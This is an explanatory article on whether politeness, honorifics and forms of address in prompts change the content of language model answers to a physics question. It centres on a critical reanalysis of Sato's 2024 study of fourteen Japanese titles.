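# How politeness and honorific forms in a prompt change the content of language model answers to science questions

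## Social cues in a question and how they reach a language model

Politeness and honorific forms express a speaker's relation to the person addressed, including closeness, rank, and respect or contempt. People also use them when they write to a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Gemini that generates text in reply to a written request, called the prompt. The program computes its reply from the whole prompt, so changing how a question is phrased can change the answer even when the question itself stays the same. Researchers disagree about how much such changes affect the content of an answer, meaning the concepts it includes, what it stresses and whether it is correct. Sato (2024) reported in *The Honorific Effect* that six models explained the conservation of momentum differently under fourteen Japanese forms of address. Much of the later work on tone has found effects that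 are small, inconsistent or absent. Science questions make a useful test because the facts do not depend on who asks. For example, the total momentum of a group of objects (mass times velocity, added up) stays constant for any questioner as long as no net outside force acts on the objects.

### Register, honorifics and the word "you"

A register is the variety of language a speaker chooses to fit the situation and their relationship with the listener. "What's momentum, then?" and "I would be grateful for an explanation of momentum" are casual and formal requests for the same explanation. English speakers choose a register mostly through vocabulary and phrasing, but in many other languages the grammar also forces a choice.

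The best-known case in Europe is the choice between a familiar and a formal "you", which linguists call the T–V distinction after the Latin pronouns *tu* and *vos*. In German, according to Helmbrecht's *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, adults who are not close call each other *Sie*, while relatives, friends and students say *du*. Adults also say *du* to children, who answer with *Sie*. Spanish has *tú* and *usted*, as APiCS's *Politeness distinctions in second-person pronouns* notes. Hindi has three forms: *tū* for intimates, *tum* for friends and juniors, and *āp* for anyone owed respect. The verb changes along with the pronoun, so the choice shows even in a command with no "you" in it. In Spanish, "explain to me" is *explícame* to a friend and *explíqueme* to a stranger. In Hindi, the command is *samjhāo* to someone addressed as *tum* and *samjhāie* to someone addressed as *āp*.

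Such pairs do not match across languages. Helmbrecht observes that a French son-in-law keeps calling his mother-in-law *vous*, where a German one says *du*. A faithful translation of a prompt may therefore still suggest a different relationship. Of the 207 languages in Helmbrecht's survey, 136 have no politeness distinction in "you", 49 have two grades and 15 have more. Speakers of the remaining 7 avoid the pronoun in polite speech; Japanese speakers, for example, call a superior by a title instead.

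That title is often an honorific, a word, suffix or grammatical form that marks respect or social rank. Japanese speakers attach *-chan* to the names of children and close friends, *-san* (roughly Mr or Ms) to almost anyone's, and *-sama* to a customer's. They call a teacher or doctor *sensei* and the holder of a doctorate *hakase*. The broader term "form of address" covers any name, title or pronoun that speakers use for the person or model they are addressing, such as "Dr Meyer" or "mate".

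A speech level is a grammatical form that shows the speaker's relation to the listener. Korean and Japanese mark it with the verb ending. Korean has six or seven levels, depending on the analysis. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a test of Korean assistants for cars, uses three of them. "I'm going" is *ga* at the intimate *hae* level, *gayo* at the politer *haeyo* level and *gamnida* at the formal *hapsyo* level. Japanese commands also vary in politeness. *J-UniMorph* (Matsuzaki, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2024), a collection of Japanese verb forms, lists "eat!" as *tabero*, an order so forceful that people seldom use it in conversation, then as the casual *tabete* and the polite *tabete kudasai*. To be even more polite, a speaker can replace the verb itself, as in *meshiagatte kudasai*. Respect for the person who acts is separate from politeness toward the listener. For example,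 *iku*, "go", becomes *irassharu* when a superior goes and *ukagau* when the speaker humbly goes to see one.

### Face and impoliteness

Linguists usually explain polite forms through the idea of face, the public self-image a person wants others to respect. Brown and Levinson based the best-known theory of politeness on this idea in *Politeness* (1987). Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Almost any request threatens negative face, since it presses on someone else's time. A teaching page, eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*, illustrates the strategies for making a request with a traveller who has no money for the bus. Positive politeness appeals to friendship, as in "Be a pal, and lend me something till tomorrow." Negative politeness apologises for the trouble and leaves room to refuse, as in "could I possibly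 borrow some money". A bald on record request, such as "Give me some money!", does nothing to soften the threat to face. The traveller can also hint by remarking that he forgot to go to the bank. Brown and Levinson thought that politeness in every culture rests on face, but other scholars dispute this.

Culpeper (1996), in *Towards an anatomy of impoliteness*, reversed the theory to describe how speakers attack face. Positive impoliteness goes against the wish to be liked, through insults, swearing or snubs. Negative impoliteness involves frightening, belittling or condescending to someone. Leaving out an expected "thank you" can also offend, as can the wrong form of address, such as a nickname for a stranger or a title and surname for a close friend. Sarcasm uses polite words insincerely. In *Strategies*, a later Lancaster University page about the framework, Culpeper warns against counting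 such forms as if each were always rude, because friends trade insults as banter. The warning also applies to prompts, since the words alone don't show whether a user who calls a chatbot *oshishō-sama*, roughly "revered master", is being respectful or joking.

### Cues that experiments often mix

Experimenters have used these categories to sort prompts, though not always as the theories define them. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, wrote requests in English, Hindi and Spanish under five headings from the two theories. Their bald-on-record example is "Explain quantum entanglement." Their example of negative politeness begins "I am sorry to bother you", which fits the theory well. But their example of positive politeness opens with "Could you please help me understand", a polite indirect request that is closer to Brown and Levinson's negative politeness than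 to an appeal to friendship. The labels are therefore an uncertain guide to what a prompt contains, and it is safer to look at the wording. The table below adds six common cues, one at a time, to the same plain request, "Explain the law of conservation of momentum."

| Cue | The question | The asker seems to be | The one asked seems to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "Professor, explain the law of conservation of momentum." | a student or junior colleague | an expert of higher rank |
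| Speech level | Korean, intimate: *Undongnyang bojon beopchigeul seolmyeonghae.* | a close friend or an elder | a friend or a junior |
| | Korean, formal: *Undongnyang bojon beopchigeul seolmyeonghasipsio.* | someone keeping a respectful distance | a stranger or a person of standing |
| Softener | "Could you please explain the law of conservation of momentum?" | someone asking a favour | someone free to refuse |
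| Flattery | "Nobody explains physics as well as you. Explain the law of conservation of momentum." | an admirer, or someone who wants something | unusually gifted |
| Insult | "Explain the law of conservation of momentum, you idiot." | angry or contemptuous | stupid |
| Threat | "Explain the law of conservation of momentum, or you will regret it." | someone with the power to punish | at the asker's mercy |

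An experimenter can vary one cue and hold the others constant. Sato changed the form of address and kept the polite verb phrase *setsumei shite kudasai* ("please explain") in every prompt. Grammar makes some cues harder to separate. *Kudasai* is both a polite verb form and the nearest Japanese equivalent of "please", so it is hard to remove "please" from a Japanese prompt without also lowering the speech level.

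*Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines several cues on a single scale from 8 (most polite) to 1 (least polite). In English, level 8 is worded "Could you please answer the question below?", level 4 omits the "please", and level 3 opens with "You are required to". Level 1 includes the insult "scum bag" and a hint of punishment. In Japanese, levels 8 to 2 differ mostly in verb forms, and only level 1 adds an insult and a threat. Native speakers ranked the sentences, so the order reflects how polite people find them. But if a model does worse at level 1 than at level 2, the insult, the threat or the oddness of the sentence could be the cause.

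The softer versions also loosen the task. In their politest English prompt for a summary, Yin and colleagues told the model to "feel free" to write two or three sentences and said it did not need to write more. At level 4 the instruction was "Don't write longer than that." A longer summary under the polite prompt might be due only to the weaker length limit, not to the politeness.

### From prompt to answer

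A title or a "please" has no channel of its own into the model. Software cuts the whole prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters, and replaces each with a number. From that sequence the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model computes again. The probability of a complete answer with the tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on is therefore a product:

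P(answer | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

The probability of each word in a model's answer depends on the whole prompt, so any token in it, including those in the form of address, can in principle shift that probability, though the shift may be far too small to notice. Spelling also matters. Sato tested the suffix *-kun* in the phonetic hiragana script and as a Chinese character, which sound the same but reach a model as different tokens.

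An early demonstration that a social cue can change the register of a model's output came from machine translation. Garcia and Firat (2022), in *Using natural language prompts for machine translation*, put the words "Your majesty:" in front of 100 English sentences containing "you" and ran them through Google Translate. They then counted the translations with a formal "you" and subtracted those with a familiar one. The result rose from −34 to 89 for Spanish and from 40 to 74 for German, but only from −6 to 11 for French. The test measured only pronouns, so it doesn't show whether such a cue would also change which physics a model uses in an explanation.

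The same prompt can also produce different answers, because the software normally draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. This is sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If the model gives token i the score zᵢ, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose that after "Momentum is a" only "vector" and "measure" are in the running, and "vector" scores one point higher. At temperature 1 the draw yields "vector" 73 percent of the time, at 0.7 it does so 81 percent of the time, and at 0.2 more than 99 percent. One draw can have large consequences, since later words depend on it: an answer that opens with "vector" is likelier to go on to directions and components.

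*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that identical prompts often get different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and Simon Willison (2025) highlights the article's main explanation, that batch size varies with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which affects rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the software picks. *Temperature zero is not determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes the company's test on Qwen3-235B, in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers that first diverged around the 103rd token. Engineers can remove the effect by using the same order of addition for every batch size, but people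 who only send questions to a commercial service cannot control this.

Run-to-run variation of this sort makes a comparison of two single answers almost worthless. If a model mentions vectors in half of its answers regardless of how it is addressed, one answer to a prompt that calls it "Professor" and one to the plain question will differ on this point half the time. With 50 answers for each wording, the shares that mention vectors will usually fall within about 20 percentage points of each other by chance, and with 500 within about 6. An experimenter therefore needs many answers for each form of address, and as many for the baseline, which is usually the question with no form of address.

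### What can change in an answer

If the answers to "Professor" differ from the baseline, they may differ in content, which includes concepts, depth and correctness. For example, more of them may mention that momentum has a direction or bring in inelastic collisions. One answer may state the law while another derives it from Newton's laws of motion, and an answer may wrongly claim that every collision also conserves kinetic energy. Length and style can change while the physics stays the same, for instance when a model adds a courteous opening or moves from plain to polite verb endings.

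Each measure captures only part of how an answer changes. Yin and colleagues scored exam questions by whether the model gave the number of the right option, and their prompts discouraged or forbade explanations, so the scores measure correctness but not the content of an explanation. Sato counted physics terms such as "vector" and "derivation", which can reveal a change of topic but not whether the sentences containing those terms are true. Jeong and colleagues scored the speech level of an answer separately from its other qualities, and describe such social signals as independent of factual correctness.

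Mehta and colleagues measured depth by how widely an answer's topics spread, conciseness by the number of distinct ideas per token, and readability by sentence and word length. They averaged these and five other scores into a single quality score. An answer can therefore score higher overall by becoming easier to read, even as it loses depth. None of the eight scores measures scientific accuracy.

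## One physics question under fourteen Japanese forms of address

Keisuke Sato's July 2024 study of honorifics is the earliest direct evidence on whether a form of address changes the content of a science explanation. Yin and colleagues had compared polite and rude prompts, some of them in Japanese, in February of that year, but mainly to see how well models performed set tasks. Sato, of a technical college in Ibaraki, Japan, asked models for an open-ended explanation and examined its content.

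### The experiment

Between 29 June and 3 July 2024, Sato sent six models the Japanese equivalent of "[model name + title], please explain the law of conservation of momentum." The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Cohere's Command R+, which ran in a chat assistant named Coral. He set the temperature to 0.7 and collected 50 answers from each model in each of the fourteen conditions, for a total of 4,200. He left out Anthropic's Claude because he had used it to help prepare the manuscript.

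The baseline prompt had neither a name nor a title. Another condition used the model's name alone, and the other twelve added a title to the name. The titles *-kun* and *-sama* each appeared in both hiragana and Chinese characters. The table gives his description of each form and the change in answer length from the baseline, averaged over the six models.

| Form of address | Usual use | Change in length |
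|---|---|---|
| No name or title | baseline | – |
| Name only | very close relationships, equals | +0.25% |
| *-chan* | children, close friends, family | −3.69% |
| *-kun* (hiragana) | boys, young men, male friends | −2.41% |
| *-kun* (character) | the same, perhaps slightly more formal | −0.21% |
| *-san* | almost anyone | +1.41% |
| *senpai* | seniors at school or work | +0.27% |
| *-sama* (hiragana) | customers, official letters | +1.93% |
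| *-sama* (character) | the same, more formal | +0.90% |
| *-dono* | ceremonial or very formal contexts | −0.12% |
| *sensei* | teachers, doctors, lawyers | +0.61% |
| *hakase* | holders of a doctorate | +4.87% |
| *shishō* | masters of a traditional or martial art | +1.99% |
| *oshishō-sama* | the same, with the greatest reverence | −1.32% |

The baseline sounds natural in Japanese because speakers often avoid naming the person they are talking to. A bare name is more unusual. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), which examined machine translations of emails, reports that a suffix such as *-san* or *-sama* almost always follows the name of the person addressed. But "Gemini" is also a product name, and people routinely mention products without a suffix, so it is hard to know how familiar the bare name would sound.

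Sato compared every condition with the baseline of no address. "Gemini-sensei" adds both a name and a title to that baseline, so the effect of the title alone can only be found by comparing "Gemini-sensei" with the bare name "Gemini". Sato does not make this comparison, but his appendix has the figures for it.

### Length

Sato counted characters, sentences and characters per sentence. On average across the six models, *hakase* drew the longest answers, 4.87 percent longer than the baseline, and *-chan* drew the shortest. The effect of *hakase* varied by model, however, so the average does not show that a respectful title consistently produces a fuller explanation. *Hakase* lengthened the answers of GPT-3.5 by 16 percent, of Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14 percent and of Command R+ by 13 percent, but it shortened those of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 12 percent and barely affected the other two models.

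Averaged over all thirteen forms of address, GPT-3.5's answers were 9.46 percent longer than the baseline and GPT-4's were 8.59 percent shorter. GPT-4's answers were shorter under all thirteen. Most of this seems to have little to do with honorifics, because the bare name alone lengthened GPT-3.5's answers by 10 percent and shortened GPT-4's by 8 percent. Compared with the bare name, the twelve titles together changed the average length by only about 1 percent in either model.

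Answer length still differed between individual titles, but also between spellings of the same title. GPT-3.5's answers averaged 274 characters when the prompt had *-kun* in hiragana and 306 when it had *-kun* as a Chinese character. That gap is about as wide as the one between *-chan* (276) and *sensei* (306), although the spelling doesn't change the rank or closeness that *-kun* expresses.

Command R+ appeared to write 6.48 percent more when the prompt included a form of address, but the increase depends on the baseline. A companion paper, Sato's *Exploring the Educational Landscape of AI* (2024), reports the same six models' answers to the plain question on the same dates. The two papers probably describe the same answers, since the average lengths are identical for five of the models. For Command R+, however, the average is 714 characters in the companion paper and 672 in the honorifics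 study. Its average under the thirteen forms of address was 715 characters, which is only about one character more than the companion paper's baseline.

The form of address also mattered much less than the choice of model. With no form of address, GPT-3.5 wrote 275 characters on average and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 848. When addressed, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote answers of about the same length but used 9 percent fewer sentences, which were about 7 percent longer.

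### Style and similarity

Sato's formality ratio compares the Japanese sentence endings *desu* and *-masu*, which are polite toward the reader or listener, with *de aru*, the plain style of textbooks and newspapers. A ratio of 1.00 appears to mean that an answer was polite throughout. Nearly every average was between 0.97 and 1.00, including those for *-chan* and *-kun*, so the models did not become casual when addressed casually. The verb in the prompt was polite in every condition, which may have helped keep the answers polite.

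Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception. Its ratio fell from 1.00 to 0.82 under *senpai*, 0.78 under *shishō* and 0.90 under *oshishō-sama*, all titles for someone senior. Sato had expected honorifics to make answers more formal, if anything. The titles seem to have made Gemini more likely to switch completely out of the polite style, rather than making every answer slightly less polite. The standard deviations, 0.38 for *senpai* and 0.41 for *shishō*, are what we would expect if about 9 and 11 of the 50 answers dropped the polite endings entirely and the rest kept them.

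Chatty and bookish Japanese both leave out *desu* and *-masu*, so the ratio alone can't distinguish them. Sato read some of the answers and found exclamation marks, colloquial wording and invitations such as "Let's learn together". One answer called the law "the stubborn guardian of the physics world". He interprets the change as a shift from academic explanation to a friendlier style for learners.

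He also measured how much the 50 answers within a condition resembled one another. Software first split the Japanese text into words, then turned each answer into a list of numbers, one for each word. In this method, TF-IDF, a word gets a high number if it is frequent in the answer and rare in the other answers. The cosine similarity of two answers a and b is

cos(a, b) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σᵢ aᵢ² × √Σᵢ bᵢ²),

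which is 0 if they share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Sato's other measure, latent semantic analysis (LSA), first compresses these lists so that words which tend to occur in the same answers count as related. Two answers can then be similar even if they use different words for the same idea.

Adding any form of address tended to make four models' answers slightly more varied, lowering their cosine similarity by 4 to 5 percent on average. Similarity rose by 4 percent for GPT-3.5 and about 3 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The biggest drop was in Command R+ under *senpai*, from 0.84 to 0.76. These figures measure how consistent the answers were within each condition. Sato did not compare answers between conditions, so the figures don't show whether the content moved away from the baseline. GPT-4 scored 0.755 with no form of address and 0.749 under *-sama*,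 its highest score for any title. Sato bases on the *-sama* score his suggestion that formal titles may bring out more standardised answers.

### Which physics the answers included

The main evidence on content comes from searches for eight groups of physics terms. Most of them mark something that a fuller explanation would add to the bare statement of the law:

- "Vector" or "direction" shows that an answer treats momentum as having a direction.
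- "Time" usually belongs to the statement that total momentum stays the same over time.
- "Derivation" points to an argument for the law, typically from Newton's third law. When two objects push on each other, the forces are equal and opposite, so one object gains exactly the momentum that the other loses.
- "Inelastic collision" refers to collisions that conserve momentum but not kinetic energy, as when two lumps of clay stick together.
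- "Conservation of energy" and "quantum mechanics" connect the law with other parts of physics.
- "Motion impetus" is an everyday description of momentum for beginners.

In the companion paper, Sato pays particular attention to the remaining term, "net force", because it makes the condition for the law more precise. The change in a system's total momentum over a time Δt is

ΔP = F_net × Δt,

where F_net is the sum of all outside forces. Many introductory texts say that momentum is conserved when no outside force acts. In fact it is enough for the outside forces to cancel. Gravity pulls a curling stone down and the ice pushes it up just as hard, so apart from friction the stone keeps its momentum although two outside forces act on it.

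The table shows how many of 50 answers contained each term, first without any form of address and then averaged over the thirteen forms. The averages are based on the counts in Sato's appendix.

| Model | Conservation of energy | Net force | Time | Derivation | Motion impetus | Inelastic collision | Vector | Quantum mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3 → 12.1 | 4 → 3.6 | 3 → 6.5 | 0 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.1 | 0 → 0.8 | 4 → 5.6 | 2 → 3.2 |
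| GPT-4 | 9 → 9.2 | 14 → 16.4 | 31 → 30.4 | 4 → 2.8 | 0 → 0.2 | 15 → 11.5 | 48 → 43.0 | 7 → 6.2 |
| Command R+ | 9 → 14.2 | 3 → 10.0 | 42 → 45.5 | 18 → 21.5 | 0 → 0 | 30 → 27.3 | 31 → 30.3 | 21 → 17.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 6 → 3.0 | 0 → 2.2 | 41 → 41.9 | 4 → 4.9 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 8.5 | 19 → 26.3 | 3 → 2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2 → 4.2 | 2 → 1.6 | 6 → 3.9 | 9 → 13.9 | 2 → 2.2 | 0 → 2.7 | 36 → 32.5 | 1 → 0.5 |
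| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 → 5.9 | 0 → 1.6 | 5 → 10.9 | 3 → 3.4 | 9 → 8.8 | 1 → 2.1 | 44 → 38.6 | 4 → 2.7 |
| Mean change | +2.4 | +2.1 | +1.8 | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Sato gives −1.3 for quantum mechanics, mainly because his summary repeats GPT-3.5's counts for net force in the quantum column.

The average changes are small. An increase of 2.4 in 50 means about 5 more answers in every 100 mentioned the conservation of energy, and chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size between two sets of 50 answers. Much of the largest increases also came from single models. Command R+ accounted for more than half of the rise in mentions of net force, and GPT-3.5 accounted for most of the rise in mentions of energy conservation. Without GPT-3.5, the average increase for energy conservation falls from 2.4 to 1.1.

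Command R+ also produced the most striking result, mentioning quantum mechanics in 31 of 50 answers (62 percent) under *oshishō-sama*, compared with 42 percent without any address. Sato suggests that highly respectful address may prompt this model to explain more advanced physics. But the model mentioned quantum mechanics less often under three other respectful titles than without any address. The share was 34 percent under *shishō* and 30 percent under *-sama*, the two parts of *oshishō-sama*. The lowest share of all fourteen conditions was 26 percent, under *hakase*, the title for someone with a doctorate.

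Command R+ mentioned a derivation most often when the prompt used a familiar title. It did so in 68 percent of answers with *-kun* in kanji, 56 percent with *-kun* in hiragana and 36 percent with no form of address. It was also the only model to add history, crediting the law to figures such as Descartes and Newton. Sato describes this as a habit of the model and does not connect it with any title.

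### Mixing up momentum and energy

Sato also found one serious error, which appeared only in GPT-3.5's answers. Some of them treated conservation of momentum as another name for conservation of energy. One began by calling it "the law of conservation of momentum (or conservation of kinetic energy)".

A simple collision shows why this is wrong. Suppose a 1-kilogram lump of clay moving at 2 metres per second hits an identical lump at rest and sticks to it. The two then move together at 1 metre per second. Their total momentum is 2 kg·m/s before and after the collision, but their kinetic energy drops from 2 joules to 1, and the other joule goes into heat and deformation.

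Sato counted 50 such errors in 900 answers, or about 5.6 percent. But his design yields only 700 answers per model, and he does not explain where the other 200 came from. Fifty errors in 700 answers would be 7.1 percent. The error was most common under *-kun* in hiragana and under *sensei*, each with 10 errors in 50 answers. Since *-kun* is familiar and *sensei* is respectful, using a more or less respectful form does not seem to have prevented the error. Sato does not give separate counts for the other conditions.

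Some of GPT-3.5's mentions of energy conservation were probably instances of this error. Under *sensei*, for example, 20 of its answers mentioned energy conservation and 10 confused it with momentum conservation. This complicates Sato's interpretation of the more frequent mentions as a sign of "a more holistic view" that links several laws, because GPT-3.5 showed by far the largest increase.

### How Sato reads the results

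Sato concludes that the models infer the social setting from a title and adjust the depth of their explanations accordingly. He says respectful titles such as *-sama*, *sensei* and *hakase* often draw fuller and more advanced explanations, while familiar ones like *-chan* lead to simpler and more focused ones. He credits the models with "a level of social intelligence" but warns that their answers reflect patterns in the training data, not real understanding or emotion.

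*-Chan* fits this reading fairly well. Its answers were the shortest on average, with slightly fewer mentions of derivations and a smaller rise in mentions of net force than most other forms. *-Kun* does not fit. Written as a character, it raised mentions of energy conservation by 4.2 answers in 50 (compared with 1.0 under *hakase*), derivations by 4.0 (1.5), time by 3.3 (1.8) and net force by 2.7 (1.7). Mentions of quantum mechanics fell most on average in the detailed counts under *shishō*, a title of deep respect.

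The claim of fuller explanations also fails for some of the models. In the appendix to Sato's paper, GPT-4 used significantly fewer physics terms in total than at baseline under eleven of the thirteen forms of address, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so under six, including *sensei* and *hakase*. Command R+ used significantly more under eight. The data therefore support a weaker conclusion than Sato's. An address at the start of the prompt may change what a particular model writes, but not in a way that follows the rank or closeness the title expresses.

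Sato acknowledges that his choice of models and honorifics may limit how widely the findings apply. He suggests that students might one day set the level of an explanation through the form of address they use, but says researchers would first have to test whether this helps anyone learn. He also calls for comparisons with other languages. Two limits he lists in the companion paper also apply here: he used only one physics concept and ran no classroom trial. Later in 2024 he studied the wording of the request itself in *The Impact of Question Styles on Response Characteristics*.

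The companies have since replaced the models he tested. Google retired Gemini 1.0 Pro in April 2025 and the two Gemini 1.5 models between May and September, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*. Cohere's *Deprecations* lists the April 2024 version of Command R+ and the Coral website as deprecated in September 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set the shutdown of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo for 23 October 2026, and by November it no longer listed either as awaiting shutdown. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to use newer models for most of it, so a different result would not by itself show that Sato's measurements were wrong.

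## Separating a real change of content from chance and from counting errors

Sato's counts of physics terms differ from title to title, but they would also differ between fourteen batches of answers to the same prompt. He ran significance tests on answer length, similarity and the total number of physics terms, but not on the counts of individual terms, which are the main basis for his claims about content. His appendix has the figures needed to test those too.

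### How large a change chance can produce

Treat each answer as either mentioning a term or not. If a share p of a model's answers mention it, the number of mentions in 50 answers varies from batch to batch with a variance of 50p(1 − p). Comparing two batches adds their variances together. The average change over six models therefore has a standard error, the typical size of a change due to chance alone, of

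SE = (1/6) × √Σₘ 50[pₘ(1 − pₘ) + qₘ(1 − qₘ)],

where pₘ is the share of model m's answers that mention the term under a title and qₘ is the share at baseline. The largest average change for "time" came under *-sama* written as a character:

| Model | Baseline | *-sama* | Change | Variance of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 12 | +9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 34 | +3 | 22.7 |
| Command R+ | 42 | 47 | +5 | 9.5 |
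| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 41 | 42 | +1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 5 | −1 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 11 | +6 | 13.1 |
| Sum | 128 | 151 | +23 | 81.1 |

The average change is 23/6, or 3.8 mentions, and the standard error is √81.1/6, or 1.5, so the change is about 2.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, about once in 90 tries.

That would be fairly good evidence if it came from a single planned comparison. But thirteen forms of address and eight terms make 104 comparisons, and about five should pass the usual 5 percent test (roughly two standard errors) even if none of the forms has any effect. By the same calculation, 19 of the 104 pass.

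The simplest correction for so many tests, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons, so a change must reach about 3.5 standard errors. Mentions of energy conservation under *senpai* rose by 5.2 per 50 answers in the appendix (5.3 in Sato's summary), which narrowly passes at 3.7 standard errors. The drop in mentions of "motion impetus" under *hakase*, from 11 to none, passes or fails depending on the exact formula. No other change is close to the threshold. Two models account for 29 of the 31 extra mentions under *senpai*, with 18 from Command R+ and 11 from GPT-3.5. Without GPT-3.5, the change falls to 2.6 standard errors.

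Results for single models need even more caution, because about 31 of these 624 results should pass by chance. Command R+ mentions quantum mechanics often under *oshishō-sama*, but only 2.0 standard errors above its baseline.

Statisticians disagree about when such corrections are necessary. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that a trial of several unrelated drugs does not need a correction, because each drug is a separate question. They favor one for a trial of several doses of the same drug, because success at any dose would support the claim that the drug works. Sato's general claim that honorifics change content is more like the second case, because a change under any title could have supported it. Molloy and colleagues also discuss a more lenient method, which limits the expected share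 of positive findings that are false. Applied to the 104 comparisons, this method leaves the same two results, *senpai* with energy conservation and *hakase* with "motion impetus".

### One baseline for thirteen forms of address

Nineteen passes are still far more than five, but they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence, because all thirteen forms of address are compared with the same 50 baseline answers from each model. If those answers happen to contain few mentions of a term, every form will seem to increase its use. When the counts all have the same variance σ², each comparison has variance 2σ², of which σ² comes from the shared baseline, so the errors of any two comparisons have a correlation of ½. As Molloy and colleagues note for drug trials with a shared control group, one false positive then makes others more likely.

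For example, 23 of the 300 baseline answers across the six models mention "net force." The totals for the thirteen forms of address range from 26 to 44, with an average of 35, and five of them pass the 5 percent test. But the variance among the thirteen totals is 26, and chance alone would give about 27, so there is no sign that it matters which form of address the prompt contains. Either any form of address makes models mention net force more often, or the baseline answers happened to mention it unusually rarely.

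The baseline for Command R+ is uncertain. In Sato's companion paper, 6 of the model's 50 answers to the plain question mention net force, compared with 3 in the honorifics study. If the baseline is 6 instead of 3, three titles pass instead of five.

Comparing the forms of address with one another, one model at a time, avoids the baseline. For two of the 48 combinations of model and term, the counts then vary by clearly more than chance, even after correcting for the number of combinations. Command R+ mentioned energy conservation in 4 of 50 answers when the prompt used its bare name and in 27 under *senpai*. Gemini 1.5 Pro described momentum as "motion impetus" in none of its answers under *hakase* and in 19 under *-kun* as a character. These results are the study's best evidence that a form of address can change content. In Command R+, however, the counts do not follow how respectful the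 form of address is. The model mentioned energy conservation often under *shishō* (23) and *oshishō-sama* (20) but rarely under *sensei* (8) and *hakase* (9).

The evidence on length is much firmer. Sato used an analysis of variance, which compares the spread of average lengths across the fourteen conditions with the spread expected by chance, given the variation within each condition. The ratio of the two, F, is about 1 if the form of address makes no difference. It ranged from 2.76 for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 8.99 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and anything above about 1.7 is significant at the 5 percent level. The result also holds without the baseline, when Sato's averages and standard deviations give an F of at least 2.5 in every model.

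A difference in length can also look like a difference in content, because a longer answer has more room for physics terms. Sato did not adjust his term counts for length.

### Respect or role

Many of the titles express respect but also give the model a role. *Sensei* and *hakase* describe it as a teacher or a scholar, and *senpai* as the asker's senior. A model might respond to that role, as it might to the instruction "You are a physics teacher", rather than to the politeness.

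Gemini 1.5 Pro's use of the everyday phrase "motion impetus" fits this explanation. The phrase appeared in none of its answers under *hakase* and in 2 under *sensei*. Titles that express respect without naming an academic role made little difference, with 10 mentions under *-dono*, 10 under each spelling of *-sama* and 8 under *-san*, compared with 9 at baseline. The model may have used more technical language because the prompt addressed it as an academic. But this pattern was found by searching through many counts, so it needs to be tested on new answers.

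### What a keyword search counts

Even a change too large to be due to chance may be misleading. A search for "conservation of energy" finds both answers that correctly link two laws and answers that confuse them. Sato found 50 such confusions in GPT-3.5's answers, which could account for nearly a third of the 160 answers that mentioned energy conservation.

A search also misses ideas that an answer expresses in other words. "The pushes from outside cancel out" states the condition for conserving momentum without using the term "net force". A model that switched to simpler language could therefore appear to leave out physics it had explained.

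A medical study, Xia's *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026), gives an idea of how large this bias can be. Xia took 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital and rewrote the patient's complaint and the history of the illness in six registers: neutral, very polite, poorly educated, anxious, dialectal and medically well informed. Every version of a case had to keep the same list of facts, such as the main symptom and when it began. Eight models received each version three times in Chinese and three times in English, for a total of 115,200 calls.

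Xia then searched the answers for keywords from the lists of facts. In the Chinese answers of the five strongest models, the share of keywords found fell from 37.1 percent for neutral records to 30.3 percent for the poorly educated register. This drop of 6.85 points was far beyond chance (95 percent confidence interval 6.18 to 7.50). Most of it came from the main symptom, where the share fell from 40.4 to 10.7 percent. The search could miss a symptom if the list had "retrosternal crushing pain" and the model repeated the patient's phrase, "a heavy pressure in the chest". The well-informed register, which used only medical terms, showed no drop, although its text was about 41 percent longer than the neutral version.

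Collecting more answers does not remove this bias and only makes the false difference more statistically significant. But different wording may not explain the whole drop, since the shares for when the illness began and for symptoms the patient did not have also fell, by 4 to 5 points each. Xia treats these smaller drops as minor.

The finding affects how to read Sato's claim that *-chan* leads to simpler explanations. If a familiar title makes a model use plainer words, a search for technical terms will find fewer of them, whether or not the explanation contains less physics.

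### Testing for the absence of an effect

An ordinary significance test cannot show that register has no effect, because a nonsignificant result may be due to too few answers. With only 50 answers per condition, a test on Sato's data could miss a fairly large effect of some titles as easily as it could produce a false one.

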